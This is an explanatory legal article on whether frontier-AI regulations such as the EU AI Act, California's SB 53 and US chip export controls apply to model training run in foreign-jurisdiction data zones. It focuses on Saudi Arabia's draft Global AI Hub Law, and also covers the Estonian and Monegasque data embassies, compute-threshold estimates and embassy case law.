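# Which states' frontier-model rules reach AI training runs hosted in foreign-jurisdiction data zones

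## What it means for a law to reach a training run

Companies produce the most capable AI models, called frontier models, in a small number of very large computations. The European Union regulates these companies through its AI Act of 2024, California through a 2025 statute, SB 53, and the US federal government through export controls on advanced chips; China and South Korea have laws of their own. A few states offer, or plan to offer, data zones, which are data centres on their own soil, or marked-off parts of them, where the law of a foreign state governs what customers store and run. The fullest plan for them is Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, which Computer Weekly, in *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope*, summed up as an offer of embassy status to foreign computer systems. A company that trains a frontier model in a data zone deals with several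 legal systems at once, and the location of the machines determines less than one might expect about which of them bind it.

### The computation and the parties to it

A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. For each batch of text, the chips pass the text through the network (a forward pass), measure how far the output fell from the target, work backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (a backward pass), and adjust every parameter slightly. Even the small language models that the European Commission examined in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) were trained on about 3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.

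A developer's staff can train a model without being near the machines. They send code and data over a network, and the finished model comes back as a file. One company can therefore design the model and decide to train it while another owns the chips and rents them out, and a third may run the building with its power and cooling. For example, a Canadian developer could rent chips owned by a Singaporean cloud company, in a data center that an Emirati firm operates in Saudi Arabia, and sell the model to customers in Germany.

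Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, agreed to rent a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips in an Indonesian data centre from a Southeast Asian cloud company, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It withdrew after the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The account rests on two unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and it leaves open whether Moonshot wanted the cluster for training or for serving users. If it is right, a US rule ended a deal whose link to the United States was the chips, since the developer, the cloud company and the data centre were all based elsewhere.

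### Making rules, judging breaches, compelling compliance

International lawyers usually divide a state's power over people and companies into three kinds, as set out in Oxman's encyclopedia entry *Jurisdiction of States* (2007). Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make rules for conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the power to decide, through courts or similar procedures, whether someone has broken a rule and what follows from the breach. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to impose those consequences by force, for instance by seizing property or making an arrest. A state can have prescriptive jurisdiction over a company but lack enforcement jurisdiction, and this causes much of the difficulty with training runs abroad.

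Enforcement has the strictest limits. In *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018), former reporters for the jurisdiction sections of the American Law Institute's influential Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law, read state practice as showing that jurisdiction to enforce "remains strictly territorial". An EU official may not enter a server hall in Riyadh, copy a model or impound the chips unless Saudi Arabia agrees, whatever the AI Act provides.

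International law gives states more room to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The old authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice allowed Turkey to prosecute a French ship's officer over a fatal collision on the high seas. Read broadly, that judgment lets a state regulate anything that international law does not expressly put off limits. Dodge and colleagues argue that practice has since changed, and that a state now needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. Oxman leaves the theoretical question open but also concludes that a state must be able to show a sufficient link.

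Three kinds of link matter most for AI. A state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders (territory), its own citizens and companies wherever they are (nationality), and conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory" (effects). The quoted limit comes from the Restatement, as reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*. Lawyers also accept narrower grounds, including harm to a state's nationals abroad, attacks on its governmental functions (such as counterfeiting its currency) and a few crimes that any state may punish. Any one of these grounds is enough, so two or three states can validly regulate the same conduct at once.

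Effects are the contentious basis for jurisdiction. The harm in the *Lotus* case was physical and easy to locate, but Oxman observes that economic harm and the spread of information are harder to place, because one act abroad can be felt in many countries and online content potentially affects all of them. A model that anyone can query over the internet raises the same problem. A training run still in progress raises a different one, because until somebody uses the model, a foreign state can point to a risk but to hardly any effect.

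Scholars disagree about the limits international law places on adjudication. Dodge and colleagues argue that customary international law, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states, doesn't limit whom a state's courts may summon. Austen Parrish, the law dean they were replying to, thinks this remakes the law. Oxman also observes that courts rarely apply another state's criminal, administrative or tax law, which matters more for AI because rules on frontier models are mostly administrative law. A Saudi court would not ordinarily fine a developer for breaching the EU AI Act, and the European Commission cannot collect the fine in Saudi Arabia by itself. A data zone complicates this because the host state (the state where the zone is located) agrees in advance that foreign law will govern, though that is a smaller step than admitting foreign inspectors.

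A state can make a rule and still be unable to enforce it against a foreign company. One example is Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database to police forces. Data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands held that it had violated the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and fined it a total of roughly €100 million. Clearview did not challenge those decisions and has ignored them, according to noyb, a privacy group that campaigns against the company. Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom working with Italy's IrpiMedia, independently found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid none of the fines. Because it did not challenge the four decisions, Clearview never tested their reach in court. It did contest the regulator's jurisdiction in Britain, and *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of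 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the three-day appeal hearing that began on 19 October 2026.

The European authorities have nothing of Clearview's within reach. noyb has since filed a criminal complaint in Austria that also targets the company's managers, reasoning that they could be arrested if they travel to Europe. A frontier developer with European customers, offices and bank accounts is far easier to reach than Clearview, wherever it trains its models. A developer with none of these could ignore a fine much as Clearview has.

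### Five triggers

Legislators have to choose a law's trigger, the fact that brings a company under it. Five triggers matter for frontier models.

The EU AI Act's main trigger is release in a market. Its duties fall on providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, which means making it available there for the first time, paid or free. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The legal basis is territorial because the release happens in the Union, even if the training happened elsewhere. This trigger leaves a gap for internal deployment, where the developer uses a model only inside the company.

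SB 53 instead covers developers that have trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so it can apply to a model that stays in-house. The difficulty is that California may have little connection to the developer. The connection is obvious if the developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, but very thin if it is in Abu Dhabi and has no staff, office or customers in California.

Rules based on **nationality** still apply when a developer trains abroad. Several US rules cover "US persons", meaning citizens, residents and companies, though definitions vary from rule to rule. A company's nationality can be unclear, because some states go by where it is incorporated and others by where it has its seat. Oxman adds that, for some purposes, a state may claim a company because the people who control it are there. An American developer that trains through a Saudi subsidiary may therefore count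 as American under one rule and Saudi under another.

The **origin of the chips** is the trigger that applied to Moonshot. Under the US foreign direct product rule, goods that a factory abroad makes with American technology can fall under American export control, which still applies when the goods are moved. The origin of goods is not among the grounds that Oxman or Dodge and colleagues list, so the US government has to justify such rules in some other way, perhaps as protecting its own security, and other governments can dispute the justification. The rule can still be effective because chip sellers and many cloud companies depend on American supply. The Jakarta Post reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers above a set amount of computing power now have 90 days to obtain a US licence.

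Hardware that has already got past export controls is harder to deal with. A Bloomberg investigation, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, traced a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips to a Shanghai data centre through Chinese loan filings. Someone had sent it there without the US licence that the law requires. American authorities can prosecute a seller who comes within their reach, but they cannot shut down a rack in Shanghai.

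**Location** is the easiest basis for jurisdiction to justify, since a state may regulate what happens in its own territory. A host state that sets up a data zone chooses not to use some of that power. Leased territory is an older parallel. Oxman notes that the state taking the lease may exercise something like territorial jurisdiction there, under the terms of the lease. The comparison is loose, because a private company rather than a foreign government would run the site in some data zones.

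### Compute thresholds

Triggers decide who is covered; most frontier rules then use the size of the training run to decide which models are. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single sum or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. Three figures recur:

- **10^23 operations.** The European Commission treats a model above this level as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. The test is only indicative. A model that does nothing except transcribe speech falls outside the category even at 10^24.
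- **10^25 operations.** Above this level the AI Act contains a presumption that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", which adds duties of testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity.
- **10^26 operations.** This is the line in SB 53, where a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than that amount.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They allow a developer to estimate its total from the hardware:

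operations = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their theoretical peak that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

NVIDIA announced in 2025 that Humain, a state-owned Saudi AI company, would install 18,000 GB300 Blackwell chips as the first phase of a much larger build. The export depends on American licences. If each chip has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and utilisation is 40 per cent, the cluster would perform 18,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.8 × 10^19 operations a second. It would pass 10^23 operations in about an hour and a half, 10^25 in 6.4 days and 10^26 in 64 days.

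The peak speed needs checking because it depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and chips run faster with fewer bits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits for the GB200, the slightly older Blackwell product, and twice that at 8 bits. For the GB300, NVIDIA lists 360 × 10^15 at 16 bits for a rack of 72 chips, or 5 × 10^15 each. This figure is higher because it assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips multiplications by zero. A wiki page titled *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* lists 360 × 10^15 with sparsity and 180 × 10^15 without for the GB200 rack. NVIDIA gives the same 16-bit total for both racks, so 2.5 × 10^15 is the sensible figure for a GB300 chip in ordinary training, which seldom benefits from sparsity.

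The number format also matters legally, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on the same chips can reach a threshold in half the time. The utilisation rate is uncertain too, though the Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples. Nvidia's announcement also does not make clear whether the 18,000 are single chips or "superchips", which in the GB200 generation hold two Blackwell processors each, according to Nvidia's specifications.

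| Assumptions for the Humain cluster | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 chips, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 6.4 | 64 |
| The same at 50% utilisation | 5.1 | 51 |
| The same at 40%, 8-bit | 3.2 | 32 |
| 36,000 chips, 16-bit, 40% | 3.2 | 32 |

Under any of these assumptions, a single training run using the entire first-phase cluster of one Saudi project could pass the EU's higher compute threshold within a week and California's within about two months.

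A developer can also estimate training compute from the model's design instead of from hardware use. For standard large language models, the Commission approximates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens. This method needs no records from the data centre, which helps when the regulator cannot enter the zone that hosts it, but the regulator must then trust the developer's figures for model size and training data. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have exceeded 10^25.

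The computation count for the systemic-risk threshold is cumulative. It includes later fine-tuning and the computation other models use to generate training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. The location of the chips doesn't matter, so a developer that does half a run in a Saudi zone and half in Texas has to add the two halves together. The count excludes tests of the finished model and failed experiments. When a developer distils a "parent" model, which means training a smaller model to imitate it, the Commission also excludes the computation used to train the parent. A company could therefore train a very large model in a data zone, keep it there, and release in Europe a distilled version whose own count is below 10^25.

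## What a foreign-jurisdiction data zone is: the Saudi draft and its precedents

The data zones that already exist in Europe are small and hold government records. Estonia, which runs much of its public administration online, keeps copies of state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg so that its services can continue if the servers at home fail. Estonians call the site a data embassy. Lawyers use the same term for the Saudi plan, but that plan is also open to commercial AI and cloud companies.

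### The data embassies in Luxembourg

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 strongly protects embassies, and Estonia could have claimed that the convention also covered its servers. Ian Walden, a law professor interviewed for Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, thought the enforceability of the convention's rules "somewhat doubtful". Laura Kask, an Estonian official, said her country did not want to be the first to test the claim in court. Estonia and Luxembourg instead signed a separate agreement on 20 June 2017. Its text is in Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill asking Luxembourg's parliament to approve it.

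Under the agreement, no Luxembourg official, whether police, judicial, military or administrative, may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, which is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. The authorities may not search the premises or seize anything there, and the equipment Estonia installs is immune "from every form of legal process". The stored data count as archives of the Estonian state. Communications to and from the site have the same protection as those of a diplomatic mission, so Estonia may encrypt them or send storage devices by diplomatic courier.

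According to the memorandum accompanying the bill, the site is not an embassy, legally or diplomatically, and the agreement gives no immunity to anyone who works there.

The agreement also has no clause that makes Estonian law apply in the room. International and EU law govern the agreement itself, supplemented by Luxembourg law where applicable. Luxembourg therefore gave up most of its enforcement jurisdiction inside the room but kept its prescriptive jurisdiction. Estonia hardly needed more, because the room's only user is the Estonian state, which Estonian law binds anyway.

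e-Estonia (2020), which publicises the country's digital government, lists ten datasets in the Estonian backup, including the court system's files, the treasury's information system and the land, business and population registers. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, and the Luxembourg parliament approved it in November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). Monaco Life's *Monaco establishes its first e-Embassy in Luxembourg* describes a site for Monaco's exclusive use that holds a duplicate of its sovereign cloud, for use after a natural disaster or cyberattack. The Monaco government claims in *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021) that the site has the same guarantees of inviolability and immunity as a physical embassy, but those guarantees do not make it an embassy.

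A company could not train a commercial model under either agreement. The Estonian one defines the protected equipment as assets that the Republic of Estonia owns and uses for storage, and it forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with its purpose. Even a training run by the Estonian government would fit these terms badly. The agreements are precedents for keeping a host state's police out of a server room, but they give no guidance on whose law governs a private company's work there.

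### What the Saudi draft calls a hub

Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) published the draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. In its announcement, CST (2025) offered one type of data centre to foreign states and two to "major AI and Cloud Computing companies" that would use them to serve customers worldwide. Lawyers' summaries of the ten-page draft agree on the outline but differ on several details that would be important to a developer.

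Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) reports that the draft defines a hub as either a whole data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated section of one. Foreign law could therefore govern one hall of a building while ordinary Saudi law governs the next. A training run fits reasonably well inside such a hub, since its chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections and developers tend to keep them together. But if a developer needed more chips than its hub contained and used some in the next hall, part of the run would be outside the zone.

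The draft provides for three kinds of hub:

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The guest country's government | An approved operator and, on most readings, its subscribers | Customers of an approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Agreements needed | Bilateral agreement between the two states | Bilateral agreement, plus an agreement with the operator | Approval of the provider and of the foreign state; no bilateral agreement required |
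| Governing law | The guest country's | The guest country's, though accounts differ about the operator | For customer content, the law of the designated foreign state |
| Immunities | Yes, within limits set by the bilateral agreement | Unclear | None specified |

### Private hubs

The private hub is the closest to the Luxembourg model. A foreign government, the guest country, runs it under its own law and for its sole use. The immunities may go further than Estonia's because the draft includes staff, whereas the 2017 agreement gives no immunity to anyone working at the Estonian site. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". How much protection each item would receive depends on the bilateral agreement,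 and a small country might well negotiate less than a large one.

The guest country is responsible for running the hub, while Saudi Arabia supplies protection and the necessary resources. Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), an article-by-article summary, adds that operations must follow international law and must not compromise Saudi infrastructure or digital goals. Local authorities may intervene in an emergency.

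A foreign government could train its own model in a private hub, and could presumably hire a company to do the work. The company could not also use the hub to train a model for its own customers, because the hub would no longer be for the guest country's sole use.

### Extended hubs

An extended hub is the first real option for a frontier developer because it has a private operator. Clyde & Co understands the operator to host either for itself or for its subscribers. O'Connell, in *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, instead reads the model as a place for a guest country's data that an approved operator manages. On Clyde & Co's reading, a developer could become an operator and train its own commercial model, while on O'Connell's it would be running a facility on a government's behalf. The regulator favours the first reading in its announcement, where it names AI companies as the target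 and mentions their customers.

The developer could not set up an extended hub by itself. Saudi Arabia would need one agreement with the guest country and another with the operator, and the competent authority, which will administer the law, would have to approve the arrangement. The guest country would also have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and with international best practice on data protection, cybersecurity and data-centre services. An American developer would therefore need the US government to sign an agreement with Saudi Arabia and guarantee the developer's compliance.

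Accounts differ on whose law binds the operator. According to Clyde & Co, the guest country's law governs the operator's services. EnterpriseAM's press summary, *Sovereign AI data centers to land in the Kingdom*, says the operator manages the hub in compliance with Saudi law while the guest country oversees its own law for the hosted data. Both could be partly right, because according to Al Tamimi's summary, operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless they have a specific exemption. A developer would then follow the guest country's law inside the server hall, and Saudi law when it hired staff for a Riyadh office or signed an electricity contract. EnterpriseAM's version would leave more of the work inside the hall under Saudi law.

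The immunities are even less certain. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) says the draft appears to give extended hubs the same or similar privileges, but calls the wording "not crystal clear". Al Tamimi reads the provisions on private hubs as applying to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, and Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes the privileges as limited. If Al Tamimi is right, an operator is protected by default, and the Saudi police may need the guest country's consent to enter. If not, a Saudi creditor could perhaps have a court seize the chips. Developers and their home governments would be wise to settle this in the agreement rather than rely on the statute.

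### Virtual hubs

The virtual hub requires no bilateral agreement. A provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs the data centre and sells cloud capacity, and the law of a "designated foreign state" governs what each customer puts there. Humain, the state-owned company planning the cluster described earlier, would meet the incorporation requirement but would still need approval.

A customer can bring in only the law of the state where it is domiciled or incorporated, and Saudi Arabia must have approved that state for this purpose. A French developer could bring French law into the hub if Saudi Arabia had approved France, but it could not choose Singapore's law instead. A developer from an unapproved state could not use the arrangement at all.

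The home state of a corporate group is harder to identify. If a developer is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Beijing, "domiciled or incorporated" could refer to either place, and the choice would decide whether Chinese law governed the model. If the group rented the chips through a new Saudi subsidiary, the customer would be a Saudi company, and there would be no foreign home state to designate. A group could therefore enter or leave the regime by changing which subsidiary signs the contract.

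The customer is protected by the designated state's law, which governs the content on the machines, and by its courts and public authorities, which have "exclusive jurisdiction" over that content. CMS expects Saudi authorities to help enforce binding orders from the designated state, although getting a model or its records out of the hub raises separate problems. The draft specifies no immunity for the building or the people in it, and Saudi officials may enter a virtual hub as they would any commercial data centre.

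### Whether a model is "customer content"

In a virtual hub, foreign law applies only to customer content, which Pinsent Masons describes as the software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that an organisation or its end users store, transmit or process through the hub. The definition was evidently written for cloud storage, and it doesn't mention models, parameters or training.

Most of what a developer brings to a training run fits the list easily. Training code is software, and the training corpus is text, images or other data. The parameters, usually called weights, are also data, as are checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that developers save so they can resume after a failure. The weights should still count as the customer's content even though the provider's chips produce them in the hub and the customer never uploads them, because the definition covers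 what the customer stores or processes there as well as what it sends. Similarly, a cloud customer's spreadsheet remains its content when the provider's processor calculates the totals.

Logs are harder to classify, and their status depends on who creates them. The developer's training software records how quickly the model's errors fall and when a run crashes, and these records are probably customer content. The provider records how many chips the customer rented, for how long, how heavily it used them and how much power they drew. It keeps these records for its own purposes, such as billing and maintenance, so they are probably not customer content and would fall under ordinary Saudi law.

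The split in jurisdiction complicates the use of the European Commission's two methods for estimating training compute. The best independent evidence for the estimate based on hardware use would be the provider's records, which would fall under Saudi law. The figures for the estimate based on the model's design would be in the developer's own files, which would fall under the law of the designated state. A regulator comparing the two estimates might have to deal with two legal systems for a single training run.

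It is also unclear whether the computation is itself content. The definition lists things, and a training run is an activity. One argument is that exclusive jurisdiction over content that a customer "processes" would mean little if it didn't cover the processing. The opposing argument is that the provider's machines do the processing in Saudi Arabia, and the provider remains a Saudi company under Saudi supervision. This is less of a problem for extended hubs, which according to CMS host an operator's infrastructure and services as well as its data and applications.

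### Which hub a private developer could use

Private hubs serve only the guest government, so a developer that wants to train its own commercial model has to either operate an extended hub, subscribe to another operator's, or become a customer of a virtual hub.

The virtual hub is easier for a developer to use than the extended hub. Middle East Briefing describes it as open to companies without state backing, and the developer would need little more than an approved home state and a contract with an approved provider. It would own no building and might have no staff in the kingdom. It would have to accept that foreign law covers its content but perhaps not the machines, and that Saudi Arabia keeps an express power to act against harmful content. The extended hub offers wider coverage and possibly immunity, but the developer's government has to negotiate for it. A company that builds its own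 cluster for several years of training has reason to want that protection, but one that rents chips for a single two-month run probably does not.

### The powers Saudi Arabia keeps

In virtual hubs, Saudi authorities may "take action" under Saudi or international law when they reasonably consider that hosting or processing customer content could be a harmful act "against the Kingdom or any other state", or interference in another state's internal affairs. The threshold is low because possible harm is enough. The provision also covers harm to other states, so Saudi Arabia would not have to show any threat to itself. If a foreign government told Riyadh that a developer was training a model in a virtual hub to attack that government's power grid, Saudi authorities would have legal grounds to act. Pinsent Masons does not define a harmful act, and it is unclear whether an ordinary frontier model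 could qualify because of what someone might later do with it.

The Council of Ministers, or its delegate, can also end any agreement or withdraw any approval to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or because Saudi Arabia no longer has diplomatic relations with a guest country. Neither power depends on a breach by the developer, so a company that had complied with every rule could lose its hub because Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with its home country. Under a general clause, nothing in the law may prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security, sovereignty or diplomatic relations.

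How long a hub's protections would last after termination probably depends on the type of hub. Al Tamimi reports that private and extended hubs would keep their privileges for whatever period the bilateral agreement specifies, and that the 120-day period relates to virtual hubs. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* (2025) supports this reading, describing an agreed period or up to 120 days according to the type of hub. Pinsent Masons instead reports that the law would continue to apply for 120 days after any termination, or longer if the notice allows it, so that customers can move their data and services elsewhere. Al Tamimi's reading is more likely because two firms support it and it gives a more precise account of the articles. The Estonian agreement, by comparison, takes 24 months to end after either side gives notice.

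For stored files, 120 days is probably enough, since a developer can copy the weights of even a very large model over a network. Moving a training run would be harder, because the developer would need a second cluster of similar size at short notice. Still, at the speed assumed earlier for Humain's first 18,000 chips, 120 days is enough for about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, so a developer that began a run on the day of termination could pass California's 10^26 threshold before the period ended. The provider would have to keep selling it capacity, though, and the government that had just ended the arrangement might not allow that.

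### Status, and similar plans elsewhere

The most recent dated accounts describe the law as a draft. The May 2026 version of CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* reported that Saudi Arabia had not enacted it. *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (Across Africa News, 9 June 2026) reported that it was still under review after the consultation, though this is a blog post and so weaker evidence. Neither account establishes the law's status in December 2026, and the final text may differ from the one that lawyers analysed in 2025.

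Hubs could not start operating as soon as the law was enacted. Reed Smith says the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the Official Gazette. The Council of Ministers would also have to name the competent authority, which CMS thinks could be CST, the Saudi Data and AI Authority or another body. Saudi Arabia would then have to approve providers and foreign states for virtual hubs, and negotiate with other governments for the other two kinds.

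Bahrain legislated earlier, in Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018 on cloud services for foreign parties. The decree lets the law of a foreign customer's home state govern content that the customer keeps in Bahraini data centres, an arrangement similar to the Saudi virtual hub. *Data Embassies*, a legal handbook from LawNet, reproduces the decree alongside the Estonian and Monegasque agreements.

India and the United Arab Emirates have made more general announcements. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, promised in her February 2023 budget speech to help other countries set up data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in Gujarat. The offer was for countries that wanted continuity for their digital services, so the plan resembles Estonia's arrangement more than a site for commercial training. France and the UAE said in February 2025 that they would set up "virtual data embassies"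 as part of an AI partnership. Both announcements were political commitments that did not by themselves create rules on whose law would govern a developer's model.

### A hub law without AI rules

As CMS points out, the Saudi draft mentions "AI" only in its title. The text refers to "advanced technologies" and their use for peaceful purposes. It does not define an AI model, set a compute threshold, or require anyone to test a model or report an accident, and the CMS guide of 2026 concludes that it "did not propose an AI regulatory framework". The same guide describes the Saudi Data and AI Authority's guideline on generative AI, which covers transparency, human oversight and risk management, as non-binding.

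A developer in a hub would therefore face Saudi rules on data centres, national security and its provider's conduct, but the draft contains no rules written for frontier models. Any such rules would have to come from another state, either because that state's law governs the hub or because the developer has set off another trigger, such as releasing the model in Europe.

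## Does the guest country's law bring its AI rules into the zone?

Suppose France signs a hub agreement with Saudi Arabia, and an approved operator trains a frontier model in the resulting extended hub without releasing it. French law governs the operator's services there. French law includes the EU AI Act, because EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so it seems to follow that the AI Act governs the training run. In steps, the argument is:

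1. The guest country's law governs the hub.
2. The guest country's law includes its rules on frontier models.
3. Those rules therefore govern a training run in the hub.

Nils Rauer, a Frankfurt lawyer at Pinsent Masons, has described the Saudi plan in similar terms, welcoming the prospect of a hub that would allow EU laws including the GDPR and the AI Act "to apply without any complex implementation procedure". He was commenting on the plan's commercial promise and did not discuss training runs. Both premises are roughly true of private and extended hubs, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

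### A statute brings its conditions with it

Most regulatory statutes set conditions for their own application, and those conditions are part of a country's law. French traffic law, for example, sets speed limits for French roads. If Saudi Arabia agreed that French law governs a data zone in Riyadh, the roads inside it would not become French roads. A judge applying French law there would likewise have to apply the AI Act's provisions on scope along with its duties. The Act's scope depends mainly on whether the developer has placed a model on the Union market, so the operator in Riyadh would have no more duties under the Act than a developer who did the same training run in Paris without releasing the model.

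Saudi Arabia can decline to apply its own law in the data hall, but it cannot amend French or EU legislation. Only the EU's legislators can decide which developers the AI Act covers.

Even if French statutes limited to France do not apply in the hall, the governing-law clause would still have plenty of effect, because French rules on contract, ownership and trade secrets seldom depend on where the parties are. They could determine who owns the model's weights, or whether an engineer who copied them broke a duty of confidence. A defender of the argument could reply that, if Saudi Arabia withdraws its law, this reading leaves the hall with no regulation at all, which the two governments can hardly have wanted. That reply has some force for criminal and safety law.

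Saudi Arabia could also fill the gap itself with a law requiring everyone in a hub to act as though the hub were in the guest country. It has the territorial jurisdiction to do so. The duty would be part of Saudi law, even if its wording came from French law, so the European Commission, whose powers come from EU law, could not fine anyone for breaching it. The law firms' summaries of the draft describe no such provision. Even if there were one, the unreleased French model would probably escape the AI Act's main duties, because treating the training run as though it took place in Paris does not release the model.

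The more realistic danger is that a Saudi rule stops applying in a hub and the guest country has no rule to replace it. Developers currently avoid little by operating outside Saudi AI law, because the kingdom has no binding rules written for frontier models. If Saudi Arabia later limited large training runs, those limits might not apply in an extended hub governed by the law of a country without them. Saudi ministers would then have to rely on the draft's national security clauses.

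Rauer's remark makes more sense as a point about continuity. CMS describes the draft as assuring customers that their data can "remain under the jurisdiction of the data owners' home country", and Clyde & Co thinks multinationals could keep working within a framework they already know. A European developer already bound by the AI Act could comply with it in Riyadh with less risk of a conflicting Saudi order. This practical benefit depends on the Act applying for some reason other than the zone.

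### An embassy stands on the host's territory

The nickname "data embassy" makes the argument from guest law seem stronger than it is. CMS compares the Saudi hubs to physical embassies and describes a data embassy as a place where a foreign country can apply its own laws instead of the host's, but international law does not treat physical embassies that way.

Article 21 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 2019, unofficial copy) requires the host to help a foreign state acquire premises "on its territory, in accordance with its laws", meaning the host's territory and laws. Article 22 forbids the host's agents to enter without the consent of the head of mission and protects the premises from search and seizure. Article 41, reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1973), still requires people with diplomatic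 immunity to "respect the laws and regulations of the receiving State". Host law therefore applies inside an embassy, but the host cannot enforce it there. Estonia's server room in Luxembourg works in much the same way.

The protection also has a purpose that a commercial training run would not serve. Denza's note *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* explains that the treaty limits immunities to what missions need to represent their states. Article 3 lists their functions, which include negotiating with the host government and reporting home on local conditions. A company that put a training cluster in an embassy could not easily claim to be doing either.

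A private hub is less protected from entry than an embassy but has more freedom from local law. Denza writes that the host may not enter an embassy without consent even in an emergency, whereas O'Connell reports that Saudi officials could enter a private hub to deal with a fire or a national emergency. But the Saudi draft would let the guest country's law replace Saudi law inside the hub, which the Vienna Convention does not require of any host.

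Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff for more than fourteen months. Twelve former hostages and the wives of two others sued Iran in California, and American judges had to decide whether the embassy counted as US territory. A US statute, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, allows some suits against foreign states over injuries "occurring in the United States", which it defines as all territory and waters subject to US jurisdiction. The plaintiffs argued that the embassy met this definition because the United States exercised jurisdiction there for certain purposes.

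In *McKeel v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (1983), the Ninth Circuit conceded that the literal wording favored the plaintiffs but ruled against them, holding that a US embassy "remains the territory of the receiving state". The United States may punish its own citizens for what they do in an embassy, but that power comes from their nationality and applies equally in a hotel across the street. The judges added that if every basis for jurisdiction turned a place into American territory, an American serviceman hit by a Greek mail truck on a US base in Greece could sue Greece in the United States.

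The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 1982 that the statute allowed such a suit. It later withdrew that opinion, reheard the case, and ruled in *Persinger v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (1984) that Iran was immune there too.

English law takes the same view of consulates. In *Radwan v. Radwan* (1972), a husband had obtained a divorce in the Egyptian consulate in London. The court held that the consulate was on English territory, so the divorce was not obtained abroad and the statute on recognising foreign divorces did not cover it.

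If a state's own embassy is not its territory, a server hall that a private company operates in Riyadh is much less likely to be. An AI statute limited to the guest country's territory would not apply there merely because the two governments had agreed that the guest country's law governs the zone.

### Statutes that name premises abroad

Legislators can extend a law to places outside their territory, but the Ninth Circuit started from the presumption, stated by the Supreme Court in 1949, that an act of Congress applies only within US territorial jurisdiction unless Congress shows that it intended otherwise. In *Erdos*, a US diplomat killed a fellow American inside a US embassy. Federal prosecutors were able to charge him when he came home because a section of the criminal code extends federal law on certain crimes to lands "reserved or acquired for the use of the United States".

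The hostages cited *Erdos* to argue that embassies count as American territory. The Ninth Circuit replied that the *Erdos* prosecution had rested on "an explicit statutory mandate", and that the definition applied only to the part of the code dealing with federal crimes, not to a civil suit against Iran. Courts later disagreed about whether the section's general wording covered land abroad. In 2001 Congress added a paragraph that expressly covers US diplomatic, consular and military premises in foreign states, but only for offences by or against US nationals.

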